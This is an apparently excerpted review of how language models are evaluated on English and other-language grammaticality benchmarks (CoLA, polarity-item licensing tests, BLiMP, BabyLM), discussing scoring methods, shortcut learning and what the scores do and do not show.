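CamemBERT does best on syntax (0.654) and worst on borrowings from English (0.506). Beauchemin and Khoury suggest that such borrowings are common in CamemBERT's pretraining text. If so, the model may score lower on them because it has learned how people use French. The borrowings category also has the fewest examples, which could explain some of the difference.

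### Why the large language models scored zero

Beauchemin and Khoury's method is a more likely explanation for the large language models' poor results than their own conclusion, that the models don't seem to have learned to judge French sentences in pretraining. The two researchers used a ready-made "zero-shot classification" tool from the software company Hugging Face. The tool turns each label into a sentence and checks whether it follows from the input, so it is designed for networks trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

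Classifying sentences as acceptable or unacceptable requires an output layer trained for the purpose. Models trained to continue text, such as Mistral and Llama, normally come without one, so the software adds a layer with random weights. Beauchemin and Khoury don't report training this layer, and without that training any model would score about 0, however good its French.

The results for the other languages fit this explanation. On English CoLA, the same method gave the large models test MCCs between −0.043 and 0.073, though they had seen more English than any other language. They beat the baseline on accuracy only in Norwegian, and only because the baseline accepts every sentence in a corpus where 68% are unacceptable; rejecting every sentence would have been more accurate than any of the models.

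*QFrBLiMP* (Beauchemin et al., 2026) later tested language models on minimal pairs in Quebec French and found that grammatical competence rises with model size. The models consistently failed on phenomena that require deep semantic understanding, a much narrower weakness than the earlier scores of zero suggested.

### The in-domain advantage outside English

Classifiers also score lower on unfamiliar publications in French, and the drop is larger than in English. CamemBERT's score falls by half on the hold-out set, from 0.578 to 0.286, while the original CoLA classifiers lose about a quarter of theirs.

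Part of the drop may come from differences between the two countries. Quebec's language office accepts both "autrice" and "auteure" for a female author, but according to Beauchemin and Khoury the Académie accepts only "auteure". The Académie's articles also concentrate on borrowings, misused words and stretched meanings, which may be harder than agreement or word order. But CamemBERT scores 0.506 on borrowings when the examples come from Quebec, so a harder mix of topics probably can't explain a drop to 0.286.

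The classifier's test score may also be inflated. Each article in the main part supplies more than nine sentences on average, often in contrasting pairs, and Beauchemin and Khoury don't mention keeping an article's sentences together when they divided the corpus. If they divided it at random, the training set contains a sentence from the same article for nearly every test sentence. A classifier could then learn from one sentence that the language office objects to "rencontrer les besoins" and apply that to another.

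The pattern is clearer with the attention features, whose score matches that of ordinary fine-tuning on the test set but falls to 0.090 on the hold-out set. In English, too, Cherniavskii and colleagues' features improved a fine-tuned network's score much more on sentences from familiar publications than on sentences from new ones.

Classifiers don't always score lower on out-of-domain sentences. RuCoLA's best classifiers show no drop, though people also found its out-of-domain sentences easier. In Japanese, the held-out journal articles typically deal with more complex phenomena than the training sources, yet Beauchemin and Khoury's scores barely change with attention features (0.252 to 0.230) and rise with XLM-R (0.262 to 0.328). All of these Japanese scores are low and vary a lot between runs, and a classifier that has learned little from its training sources wouldn't be expected to do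 much worse on new ones.

### A CoLA classifier as a fluency score

Developers of systems that generate text can also use acceptability classifiers to check automatically whether the output is good English. Many standard measures only compare the output with a reference sentence written in advance, by counting shared words or comparing meanings, so they can give a high score to a garbled sentence that contains the right words.

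*RoMe* (Rony, Kovriguina and colleagues, 2022) added a BERT classifier trained on CoLA to such a comparison. Its metric uses a small network to combine three numbers into one score: the output's similarity to the reference in meaning, its similarity in sentence structure, and the classifier's probability that the output is acceptable.

The classifier gives 0.94 to "Munich is situated in the south of Germany" and 0.17 to "Elon elon elon elon founded tesla tesla tesla". It can't replace the comparison with the reference, because "Munich is situated in the north of Germany", which is false, is equally good English.

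Rony and colleagues report that the classifier is right on 80.6% of CoLA's out-of-domain test sentences. Labelling every sentence acceptable would score about 69%, and the PhD students' majority vote matched the labels of 91% of the out-of-domain sentences they judged. In Beauchemin and Khoury's experiments, an English BERT with almost the same out-of-domain accuracy had an MCC of 0.544. A metric built on this classifier therefore relies on fairly noisy judgments, even on linguists' sentences.

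On generated text, the classifier helped only slightly. Rony and colleagues tested their metric on 100 responses from dialogue systems, adding its parts one at a time. Adding the classifier raised the metric's correlation with human ratings from 0.691 to 0.701. With only 100 responses, a gain that small could be due to chance.

They also damaged sentences on purpose and asked three people to rate the results. RoMe's correlation with the ratings of grammatical correctness ranged from 0.14 for sentences with replaced names to 0.28 for passive sentences. These correlations are low for a score that is supposed to reflect grammar, though they are for the whole metric rather than the classifier alone.

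One of these tests replaced words with a meaningless token, as in "x is a cheap restaurant AAA AAA". RoMe's correlation on this test was 0.23, compared with 0.09 for the best of the older metrics, so judging grammar directly may have helped. But the classifier had little chance to learn about such errors, because CoLA's creators had removed made-up words and completed fragments. This cleaning made CoLA a better test of grammar, but it also removed some kinds of error found in generated text.

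RuCoLA is better evidence on whether training on linguists' contrasts helps a classifier detect machine errors, because it tests the classifier's own judgments. Mikhailov and colleagues see practical potential in their classifiers because most of them caught a high share of hallucinations. But the best classifier missed more than a third of the hallucinations, while the students missed about 15%. It may be good enough to filter out some of the worst output, though not to replace a human reader.

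The largest models used to generate RuCoLA's machine-made sentences had 1.2 billion parameters. Their repetitions and half-finished translations may not be typical of the errors that much larger models make today.

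## One grammatical rule measured in five ways

An overall CoLA score gives little information about any one construction. In *Investigating BERT's Knowledge of Language* (2019), Warstadt and colleagues, a team that included two of CoLA's three creators, used five methods to test BERT on a single rule of English. The methods gave clearly different results for the same network.

### Words that need a licensor

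The rule governs negative polarity items, words such as "any" and "ever" that fit in negative sentences but not in plain positive ones:

- Mary hasn't eaten any cookies.
- \*Mary has eaten any cookies.
- \*Any cookies haven't been eaten.

The negation in the first sentence is a licensor, an expression that allows a polarity item such as "any" to appear. The second sentence has no licensor. The third has one, but "any" is outside its scope, the part of the sentence where it allows polarity items. A sentence with a polarity item is acceptable only if the item is within a licensor's scope.

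Licensors other than negation appear in "if she ever calls", "has she ever called?" and "the nicest person I have ever met". According to a popular theory, all licensors allow inferences from a set to a subset. "I haven't been to France" implies "I haven't been to Paris", whereas "I have been to France" doesn't imply "I have been to Paris". But the theory doesn't cover questions or "only", and linguists have not agreed on any account that covers all licensors. So it isn't obvious what a network could learn from negation that would help it with questions.

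### Eight sentences and five pairs

Warstadt and colleagues varied three features of a sentence: whether it has a licensor, whether it has a polarity item, and whether the item is in the licensor's scope. Where a sentence lacks a licensor or a polarity item, a similar word takes its place. Here "that" replaces "whether" and "often" replaces "ever":

| | Licensor | Polarity item | In scope | Sentence |
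|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Those boys wonder whether the doctors ever went to an art gallery. |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | \*Those boys ever wonder whether the doctors went to an art gallery. |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Those boys wonder whether the doctors often went to an art gallery. |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | Those boys often wonder whether the doctors went to an art gallery. |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | \*Those boys say that the doctors ever went to an art gallery. |
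| 6 | No | Yes | No | \*Those boys ever say that the doctors went to an art gallery. |
| 7 | No | No | Yes | Those boys say that the doctors often went to an art gallery. |
| 8 | No | No | No | Those boys often say that the doctors went to an art gallery. |

Two of these sentences form a minimal pair if they differ in one feature and only one of them is acceptable. That gives five pairs:

- Three pairs differ in the polarity item, "ever" against "often" (2 and 4, 5 and 7, 6 and 8).
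- One pair differs in the licensor (1 and 5).
- One pair differs in scope (1 and 2).

In the three polarity-item pairs, the bad sentence is always the one with "ever", so a classifier that gives a low score to every sentence containing "ever" gets all three right without any information about licensors. It also labels seven of the eight sentences correctly, for an MCC of 0.77. Only the licensor pair and the scope pair require the rule.

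### The generated sentences

A program produced 136,000 such sentences by filling templates with words from a vocabulary of more than 1,000. They cover two polarity items, "any" and "ever", and nine environments, or kinds of licensor. Each environment has 10,000 training, 1,000 development and 1,000 test sentences. Each group of eight sentences stays within one of these sets, so a classifier is never tested on sentences from a group it trained on.

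To check the labels, Warstadt and colleagues had 20 native speakers rate each of 500 sentences from 1 to 6, and counted 4 or more as acceptance. The ratings agreed with the labels 82.8% of the time. The table gives the share of sentences that most raters accepted:

| Environment | Example | Labeled acceptable | Labeled unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverbs | the guests who rarely love any actors | 70% | 8% |
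| Conditionals | if the pedestrian passes any schools | 88% | 38% |
| Determiner negation | no customers thought that any dancers bought the dish | 90% | 11% |
| Sentential negation | these drivers have not thought that any customers have lied | 80% | 28% |
| Only | only the children have known any dancers | 90% | 6% |
| Quantifiers | every actress who was talking about any high schools | 55% | 4% |
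| Embedded questions | the boys wonder whether the doctors went to any art galleries | 98% | 8% |
| Simple questions | has the guy worked with any teenagers? | 96% | 33% |
| Superlatives | the nicest actress that any customers had criticized | 75% | 8% |

Agreement was higher for "ever" (87.3%) than for "any" (78.3%). Warstadt and colleagues think that raters sometimes understood "any" in its free-choice sense, as in "Any child can do it", which needs no negation. The quantifier sentences had a different problem, which was that most raters rejected 45% of those the program had labeled acceptable. Each figure rests on a few dozen sentences at most, but the quantifier labels evidently don't match what most speakers accept.

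### The five measurements

1. Boolean classification: as with CoLA, a classifier fine-tuned together with BERT judges single sentences, and its score is an MCC.
2. Absolute pairs: the same classifier judges both sentences of a minimal pair, and passes only if it accepts the good one and rejects the bad one.
3. Gradient pairs: the classifier passes if it merely gives the good sentence a higher score than the bad one.
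4. Cloze test: with the differing word hidden, BERT without any fine-tuning has to give a higher probability to the word from the good sentence.
5. Feature probes: small classifiers on a frozen encoder predict whether a sentence has a licensor, whether it has a polarity item and whether the item is in scope. None of these features determines acceptability by itself.

The cloze test works only for pairs of equal length that differ in a single word, so it cannot be used on the scope pairs, where "ever" changes position.

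Some invented scores show how the absolute and gradient measures differ. Suppose that four classifiers, each with a cut-off of 0.5, score the scope pair from the table:

| Classifier | "wonder whether the doctors ever went" | "\*ever wonder whether the doctors went" | Gradient | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 | Pass | Fail |
| B | 0.9 | 0.2 | Pass | Pass |
| C | 0.4 | 0.3 | Pass | Fail |
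| D | 0.6 | 0.8 | Fail | Fail |

Classifier A scores the sentence lower when "ever" is moved, but still labels it acceptable. Any classifier that passes the absolute test on a pair also passes the gradient test, so the gradient test cannot be harder. Random guessing passes the absolute test only a quarter of the time.

### What BERT scored

BERT had an MCC of 1.0 in all nine environments when it was trained and tested on the same one. These scores are less impressive than they sound because the test sentences come from the same templates as the 10,000 training sentences. In the quantifier environment, BERT also matched labels that often contradicted the judgment of most raters, so it must have learned the program's rule, whatever it knew about English.

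Warstadt and colleagues trained BERT on eight environments and tested it on the ninth to find out whether it had learned licensing as one general rule. The MCC fell in every environment. It stayed above 0.9 in some, including conditionals and sentential negation, but dropped to 0.58 in simple questions.

The 0.58 is what a classifier would get by rejecting every sentence with "any" or "ever" and accepting all the others. A simple question licenses polarity items throughout the sentence, so this environment has no scope violations and only four sentences to a group:

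- Has the guy worked with any teenagers?
- Has the guy worked with the teenagers?
- \*The guy has worked with any teenagers.
- The guy has worked with the teenagers.

Such a classifier wrongly rejects the first sentence and gets the other three right, which gives an MCC of 2/√12, or 0.58. Other combinations of errors could produce the same score, so the match doesn't prove that BERT behaved this way. But a score of 0.58 isn't evidence that BERT had learned that questions license "any".

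Simple questions may be hard because they have no licensing word. In the other environments, a classifier can look for words such as "not", "if" or "only". *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing* (Jumelet, Denić and colleagues, 2021) points out that licensing in simple questions depends instead on the structure of the whole sentence.

On gradient pairs, BERT was nearly perfect for all three kinds of contrast in nearly all environments. On absolute pairs, it was still nearly perfect when the sentences differed in the polarity item but did worse when they differed in licensor or scope. Its scores thus tended to move in the right direction but did not always cross the cut-off. A bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, was also nearly perfect on the polarity-item pairs, as expected from how those pairs are built.

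In the cloze test, BERT's accuracy on polarity-item pairs was between 0.76 and 0.93, depending on the environment. This shows that BERT had learned something about these sentences from pretraining alone, though word frequency may have helped, since "the" is much more common than "any" and is always the right answer when the test compares the two. Accuracy on licensor pairs varied far more. It was especially high for conditionals, sentential negation and "only", and low for quantifiers and superlatives. Frequency may have lowered accuracy on superlatives, where BERT had to give a word like "nicest" a higher probability than the more common "nice".

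The probes were almost always right about whether a sentence had a licensor, but inconsistent about scope. The bag-of-words model also detected licensors almost perfectly. Warstadt and colleagues suggest that its word vectors for licensors are similar because licensors tend to occur near polarity items, and that BERT might rely on the same cue. Detecting scope requires at least some information about word order, and BERT did better at it than the bag-of-words model. Fine-tuning on the generated sentences improved scope detection, so a probe of the fine-tuned network partly measures what the network learned from the labels.

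### Training on CoLA or on the rule itself

The researchers also trained BERT on CoLA and tested it on the generated sentences. In most environments it scored lower than when it was trained on polarity items, even though CoLA covers much more of English. A classifier with a good overall CoLA score may therefore handle this rule less well than BERT can learn to.

The ranking reversed on 104 sentences that another team had written by hand for *Structural Supervision Improves Learning of Non-Local Grammatical Dependencies* (2019). Training on CoLA worked better on these sentences than training on thousands of generated sentences about the same rule.

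Unlike the generated paradigm, the handmade set includes sentences in which the polarity item comes after a licensor but outside its scope. In the eight sentences above, "ever" is out of scope only when it comes before "whether", so the rule "the licensor must come first" works as well as the real one. CoLA's more varied sentences may have made BERT less likely to learn this kind of shortcut. But the handmade set has only 104 sentences, so the reversal needs support from other experiments.

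Warstadt and Bowman (2020), in *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?*, tested directly what BERT learns when word order and structure give the same answers. They fine-tuned it on pairs like these:

- Kids who saw the cats won't get any dogs.
- \*Kids who saw any cats won't get the dogs.

A classifier could learn from them that "any" must be in the scope of the negation, or just that the negation must come first. The test pairs separate the two rules:

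- Kids who won't see any cats get the dogs.
- \*Kids who won't see the cats get any dogs.

In the second sentence the negation comes first, but its scope ends with the clause about the cats. Warstadt and Bowman trained 20 classifiers from different random starts. All 20 scored perfectly on new pairs of the same kind as the training pairs. A classifier got credit for a test pair only if it judged both sentences correctly. The median score on the test pairs was about 0% and the best was 32%, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing.

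Six of the 20 consistently accepted sentences with the polarity item near the end and rejected the others, a pattern the researchers had not predicted. Even a perfect score on one construction did not carry over to a closely related one. This wasn't a general weakness of BERT, since every classifier scored above 99% on the test pairs in a parallel experiment on word order in questions ("Has the man seen the cat who is going?").

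People have some trouble with these sentences too. "\*Kids who won't see the cats get any dogs" is a polarity illusion, a sentence that can seem acceptable because it contains a negation in the wrong place. *Noisy memory encoding explains negative polarity illusions* (2026) attributes the effect to readers' imperfect memory of what they have just read. Shin and Song (2021), in *BERT, a deep-learning language model, learns NPI licensing*, concluded that BERT is not subject to this illusion. The 2020 experiment doesn't rule out their conclusion, because it shows which rule BERT inferred from ambiguous labels, and those labels may have led it away from something it had already learned.

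### Transfer without labels

The 2019 study left open whether a network that learns only from ordinary text treats the nine environments as one category. To test this, Jumelet and colleagues trained LSTM language models on about 90 million tokens of Wikipedia, then trained new models after removing every sentence in which a polarity item followed a licensor from one of the environments. They kept sentences that had those licensors but no polarity item.

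They compared the probability of the polarity item after two beginnings, such as "ever" after "Did the boy" and after "The boy did". This table gives the share of cases in which the licensing context made the item more likely:

| Environment | Full text | Polarity items removed from this environment |
|---|---|---|
| Adverbs | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Conditionals | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Determiner negation | 0.93 | 0.89 |
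| Sentential negation | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Only | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Quantifiers | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Embedded questions | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Simple questions | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Superlatives | 0.76 | 0.72 |

Accuracy fell by about eight percentage points on average but stayed well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The models had almost never seen "ever" with these licensors, so they must have generalized from other environments. Jumelet and colleagues report that *Language Modelling as a Multi-Task Problem* (2021), which uses the same nine environments, also found that models use evidence from related environments efficiently.

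Models can apparently do without examples of licensed polarity items in one environment, but not in all of them. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed every sentence their filters could find with a licensed polarity item in any environment. A model trained on the full 5.6 billion tokens chose the right sentence in 86% of 100 polarity-item pairs. A model trained on the filtered text did so in 54%, which is about chance.

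Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* that a good score can also depend on a small part of the training text. Their small Transformers, trained on Wikipedia, reached 82% on minimal pairs with "only". The researchers estimated which sentences had influenced the models most, leaving aside those that directly showed the rule. They removed the top 60,000, about 2.5% of the text, and retrained the models. Accuracy fell 42 points more than when they removed a random group of similar sentences.

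Simple questions were again the hardest. Dai and colleagues' models chose the right sentence only 31% of the time, well below chance, whereas the LSTMs got 72%. The two teams took their text from the same Wikipedia corpus but measured different things. Dai and colleagues compared the probabilities of whole sentences, which also depend on how common questions are in the training text, and an encyclopedia contains few questions. Jumelet and colleagues avoided whole-sentence comparisons for a similar reason, so part of the gap may come from the measure rather than the models.

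### How far one rule and one network can go

Warstadt and colleagues conclude that researchers should test a network's knowledge with several methods. A high score may hide differences that a harder test would reveal, and a low score doesn't show that a network lacks systematic knowledge, because an easier test might reveal it. Their results support both warnings. If they had used only gradient pairs, BERT would have seemed to know the rule almost completely.

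The researchers also say that BERT falls short of human performance in one sense, because theories of generative grammar treat a speaker's knowledge as categorical and BERT's is not. Their own human ratings make this standard questionable. On quantifiers, most raters accepted barely half of the supposedly good sentences, so the raters would probably fail many absolute pairs too. The researchers acknowledge that the ratings are also gradient.

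The five methods are also not fully independent, because Boolean classification, absolute pairs and gradient pairs all score the outputs of the same fine-tuned classifiers. These three can disagree because they differ in how much they require of a classifier. Only the cloze test and the probes of BERT without fine-tuning directly test what BERT had learned before fine-tuning.

A more basic objection is that one rule and one family of networks are a narrow base for general advice. Polarity items are unusual in depending on both meaning and structure, and "any" and "ever" are unusually flexible among them. "Either" is much stricter. It works in "She does not drink milk either" but not in "\*Does she drink milk either?" *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which language models learned items with few licensing environments more easily than flexible ones like "any".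 The gaps between methods could therefore be larger or smaller for another polarity item, let alone another rule.

Güven and colleagues tested 12 newer multilingual models on 12,866 polarity-item pairs in 33 languages, made by altering natural sentences. All 12 models scored above 98% on the English pairs, while a model that predicts each word from the previous four scored 62.3%. The 12 models averaged 92% across all the languages, with Icelandic lowest at 77.7%. Every model was less accurate when more words separated the licensor from the polarity item, though the effect was weaker in larger models.

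Their English set leaves out conditionals, which are poorly suited to minimal pairs, so it doesn't cover every environment in the 2019 study. It also tests only which of two sentences a model ranks higher. In the 2019 study, fine-tuned BERT already looked nearly perfect on that kind of measure but still made errors on the absolute test.

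## Minimal pairs without training: BLiMP set against CoLA

BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, has no training set. It extends the comparison of sentence pairs from polarity items to a much wider range of English grammar. Two of CoLA's three creators helped build it. Since 2020, several teams have scored the same models on both BLiMP and fine-tuned tasks, including CoLA.

### How the pairs work

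BLiMP consists of 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, each set about a single contrast. Warstadt and colleagues wrote a template for each set, and a program filled it with words from a vocabulary of more than 3,000. The two sentences in a pair are equally long and differ in at most one vocabulary item or in word order. The table lists the 12 categories, with an example of each and the share of pairs that individual people and GPT-2 got right. GPT-2 is a left-to-right language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

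| Category | Sets | Example | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive agreement | 2 | Many girls insulted themselves (\*herself). | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| Argument structure | 9 | Rose wasn't disturbing (\*boasting) Mark. | 78.3% | 90.0% |
| Binding | 7 | Carlos said that Lori helped him (\*himself). | 80.1% | 87.3% |
| Control and raising | 5 | There was bound (\*unable) to be a fish escaping. | 80.5% | 83.9% |
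| Determiner-noun agreement | 8 | Rachelle had bought that chair (\*chairs). | 93.3% | 92.2% |
| Ellipsis | 2 | … one important book and Stacey cleans a few (\*one book and Stacey cleans a few important). | 86.6% | 85.0% |
| Filler-gap | 7 | Brett knew what (\*that) many waiters find. | 81.3% | 86.9% |
| Irregular forms | 2 | Aaron broke (\*broken) the unicycle. | 84.1% | 97.0% |
| Islands | 8 | Which bikes is John fixing? (\*Which is John fixing bikes?) | 70.6% | 84.9% |
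| Polarity items | 7 | The truck has clearly (\*ever) tipped over. | 78.9% | 88.1% |
| Quantifiers | 4 | No boy knew fewer than (\*at most) six guys. | 71.3% | 86.6% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 6 | These casseroles disgust (\*disgusts) Kayla. | 89.0% | 90.9% |

A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability than the unacceptable one. GPT-2 scored 81.5% overall. An LSTM and an early Transformer, each trained on roughly 100 million tokens of Wikipedia, scored just under 70%. A 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four, scored 61.2%.

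BLiMP uses minimal pairs to test language models without training a classifier, and because there is no generally accepted way to turn a model's probabilities into a yes-or-no judgment of a single sentence.

BLiMP checked its labels by having about 20 native speakers judge five pairs from every set. Like the models, the speakers chose between the two sentences in each pair. The majority agreed with the label on 96.4% of the pairs, and individuals agreed in 88.6% of their judgments. BLiMP kept a set only if the majority agreed with the label on at least four of its five pairs, which excluded two sets.

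A vote made much less difference on CoLA, where the PhD students' majority agreed with the labels only one to three percentage points more often than the average student did. Voting cancels out individual slips, so much of the disagreement with BLiMP's labels seems to be noise, whereas people who disagree with CoLA's labels tend to disagree with the same ones. GPT-2 is seven points behind the average individual on BLiMP but 15 behind the majority, so the choice of human score also affects how a model compares.

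A good score on a category doesn't prove that a model has learned the rule behind it. Four of the filler-gap sets test the rule that "what" needs a gap later in the clause and "that" doesn't allow one. The models did fairly well when the bad sentence lacked a necessary gap, as in "\*Brett knew what many waiters find a key", but failed when it had a forbidden one, as in the table's example. A model that had learned the rule should handle both.

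### Scoring a masked model

BERT can't assign a string probability in the usual way, because it learned to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Researchers instead hide each token in turn, record the probability BERT gives to the right one, and add up the logarithms. The result is called the pseudo-log-likelihood:

PLL(s) = log P(s₁ | rest) + log P(s₂ | rest) + … + log P(sₙ | rest)

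"Rest" stands for all the other tokens of the sentence. Here is how it might work for one pair, with invented probabilities:

| Hidden word | The cats annoy Tim | \*The cats annoys Tim |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| cats | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| annoy / annoys | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| Tim | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| PLL (natural logarithm) | −15.6 | −21.6 |

The agreement error lowers a masked model's score twice, since "annoys" is unlikely after "cats" and "cats" is unlikely before "annoys". In a left-to-right model, the mismatch can't affect the score until the verb. PLL also isn't a true probability, so BLiMP measures slightly different things in masked and left-to-right models, even when their accuracy is the same.

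If a model splits "unicycle" into the tokens "uni" and "cycle", hiding one leaves the other visible, which makes the hidden one easy to guess. Popa, Feroiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *BLiMP-RO*, a set of minimal pairs for Romanian, that this inflates the scores of words split into several tokens and that a word-level variant avoids the problem.

Whole-sentence scores have another weakness, which also affects left-to-right models. A model might score "The cats are numerous" above "\*The cats is numerous" only because "numerous" is much more common after "are" than after "is". BLiMP therefore also compares only the probability of the critical word, on the sets that allow it. The two methods gave broadly similar averages, though the early Transformer did much worse on agreement and binding with whole-sentence scores.

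### More text, higher scores

Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, tested 12 versions of RoBERTa that had learned from between one million and one billion words, three for each amount. They compared these with the standard RoBERTa-base, which learned from about 30 billion. The table gives the average BLiMP accuracy for each amount of text:

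| Words of pretraining text | All pairs | Subject-verb agreement | Argument structure | Islands | Quantifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 58.6% | 53.2% | 60.2% | 49.3% | 65.8% |
| 10 million | 72.0% | 77.5% | 70.5% | 50.6% | 61.3% |
| 100 million | 78.4% | 84.2% | 76.9% | 62.0% | 62.4% |
| 1 billion | 81.8% | 89.5% | 79.7% | 66.5% | 67.0% |
| 30 billion | 85.4% | 91.9% | 83.5% | 80.7% | 69.8% |
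| Individual people | 88.6% | 90.9% | 90.0% | 84.9% | 86.6% |

The models learned agreement first, probably because many sentences contain several examples of it and the words involved are often close together. They took far longer to learn islands. BLiMP estimated that its LSTM and early Transformer would need more than 10²⁰ tokens to match people on the hardest categories, but RoBERTa came within about four points of human accuracy on islands with 30 billion words. Performance on quantifiers barely improved.

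Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on five tasks from SuperGLUE, such as answering questions about a passage. Those scores rose fastest after the first billion words, and most had not leveled off at 30 billion. A model trained on 100 million words is close to RoBERTa-base on BLiMP but well behind it on these tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the tasks require common-sense knowledge, or that a model may represent a grammatical feature before it can use that feature.

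None of the five tasks is CoLA, and tasks that depend on knowledge of the world would improve late anyway. The late improvement therefore doesn't show a difference between trained and untrained tests of grammar.

### The same models on CoLA and BLiMP

*Trained on 100 million words and still in shape* provides a direct comparison. Its nine BERT-style networks differ only in their pretraining. The researchers fine-tuned each network on CoLA five times and averaged the development scores, and they used PLL to score BLiMP. The pretraining text is the British National Corpus in every row except the last.

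| Pretraining | CoLA (MCC) | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding single tokens | 0.572 | 83.4% |
| Hiding whole words | 0.583 | 80.1% |
| Hiding longer stretches | 0.587 | 84.2% |
| Single tokens, plus spotting passages from different documents | 0.597 | 83.3% |
| Single tokens, plus putting passages in order | 0.579 | 82.2% |
| Single tokens, twice the training steps | 0.575 | 83.5% |
| Single tokens, half the steps | 0.600 | 83.5% |
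| Single tokens, a quarter of the steps | 0.583 | 83.2% |
| Single tokens, Wikipedia and books | 0.594 | 82.0% |

The researchers don't report a correlation between the two columns, but it works out at 0.06, so neither score helps to predict the other. However, these networks are too similar to settle the question, because their CoLA scores span only 0.028, while the five runs of a single network have standard deviations of up to 0.019. The comparison shows that CoLA and BLiMP can't be relied on to agree about small improvements, but it can't show whether they agree about large ones.

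BLiMP and CoLA disagree most clearly on the network that learned by filling in whole words, which has the lowest BLiMP score by almost two points but an ordinary CoLA score. The researchers attribute the low score to the scoring method, PLL, which sometimes hides only part of a word, something this network never encountered in pretraining. Its accuracy was 13 points lower on argument structure and nine points lower on subject-verb agreement than with single-token pretraining, but two points higher on islands. Someone who saw only its BLiMP score might conclude that it knew less grammar.

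Changes to a network's design can also affect the two kinds of test differently. When the researchers used a simpler way of marking word positions, BLiMP accuracy rose by 0.6 points while accuracy on a fine-tuned inference task fell by 1.1. They think the simpler method gives better probabilities for the first few words of a sentence but is harder to adapt in fine-tuning.

### What the BabyLM rounds add

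The BabyLM Challenge covers a wider range of models, because teams enter models with very different designs. In the first round, in 2023, the organizers scored them on BLiMP and, after fine-tuning, on ten tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, including CoLA. They had first tried those ten tasks without fine-tuning, but their own baseline models often did no better than guessing.

The scores below come from *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*. MSGS, in the last column, tests which rule a network infers when its training labels fit both a grammatical rule and a superficial one, such as whether the sentence contains "the". A score of 1 means the network always follows the grammatical rule, and −1 means it always follows the superficial one.

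| Model | Words of text | BLiMP | Fine-tuned tasks | MSGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, for comparison | 30 billion | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| BootBERT | 100 million | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.28 |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| McGill-BERT | 100 million | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| Best baseline | 100 million | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| MLSM | 10 million | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
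| McGill-BERT | 10 million | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Best baseline | 10 million | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.10 |

For each amount of text, BLiMP and the fine-tuned tasks rank the models in the same order. Across the eight models trained for the challenge, the correlation between the two is 0.94. Adding the top three entries from a third track with looser rules weakens the correlation. So the measures agree when models differ a lot, at least for these few systems. However, CoLA makes up only a tenth of the fine-tuned average and could rank the models differently. The organizers removed examples containing words that were rare in the smaller corpus, so these scores aren't comparable with those from other papers.

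The MSGS column helps explain how a network can do well on BLiMP and still use its knowledge poorly after fine-tuning. ELC-BERT and McGill-BERT, each trained on 100 million words, are one point apart on BLiMP, but ELC-BERT follows the grammatical rule much more consistently on MSGS. Fine-tuning on CoLA can also leave open whether a network follows a grammatical rule or a surface pattern.

The later rounds changed the conditions more than the basic comparison. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Mueller, Ross and colleagues, 2024) describes improved text corpora and a track for models that learn from images as well as text. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) notes that the first two rounds let models go through the text any number of times, but the third and fourth allow ten passes. It also reports that realistic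 child-directed text has mixed effects on scores, and that models trained on it generally don't reach human level on tests of syntax. The latest round, in 2026, has two English tracks and one that adds Dutch and Chinese, according to *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026).

### Could simple rules pass the test?

The BLiMP paper took the 5-gram model's low score as a sign that local word patterns aren't enough to solve the benchmark. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) questioned this in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*. They trained two 5-gram models on transcripts of speech to children, one on the words and one on their parts of speech. On about a third of BLiMP's sets, at least one of these models beat BabyBERTa, a small Transformer trained on the same transcripts.

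They then wrote a simple rule for each set, using only features like word order and word endings. The rules averaged 84.35% and solved 14 sets perfectly, about matching the 84.2% average Zhang and colleagues list for BERT. The agreement sets show how simple rules can score this well. In four of the six subject-verb sets, the subject is right next to the verb. In the other two, another noun comes between them, but the subject is always the first noun in the sentence.

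The researchers wrote these rules knowing what each set tested, but a language model isn't given that information. Training only to predict text doesn't favor learning a different shortcut for each set. A model could still have learned a general shortcut, such as matching the verb to the first noun, but GPT-2 evidently hadn't. Its accuracy fell by 22 points when a misleading noun came between subject and verb, as in "The sisters of Cheryl bake", whereas a model that matched the verb to the first noun would have lost no accuracy. The objection is stronger against the averages, which include many sets that require almost no knowledge of structure.

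Vázquez Martínez and colleagues propose using the LI-Adger dataset instead. It combines the sentences that Sprouse and his colleagues tested from *Linguistic Inquiry* with those from Adger's textbook. The dataset has 519 sentence types, with eight plausible, handwritten sentences of each, which many people had already rated. The researchers arranged the sentences into 2,391 minimal pairs and found that every model they tested was further from human performance than models are on BLiMP. After they corrected its scores for length and word frequency, a model that predicts each word from the previous two did about as well as the BabyBERTa models.

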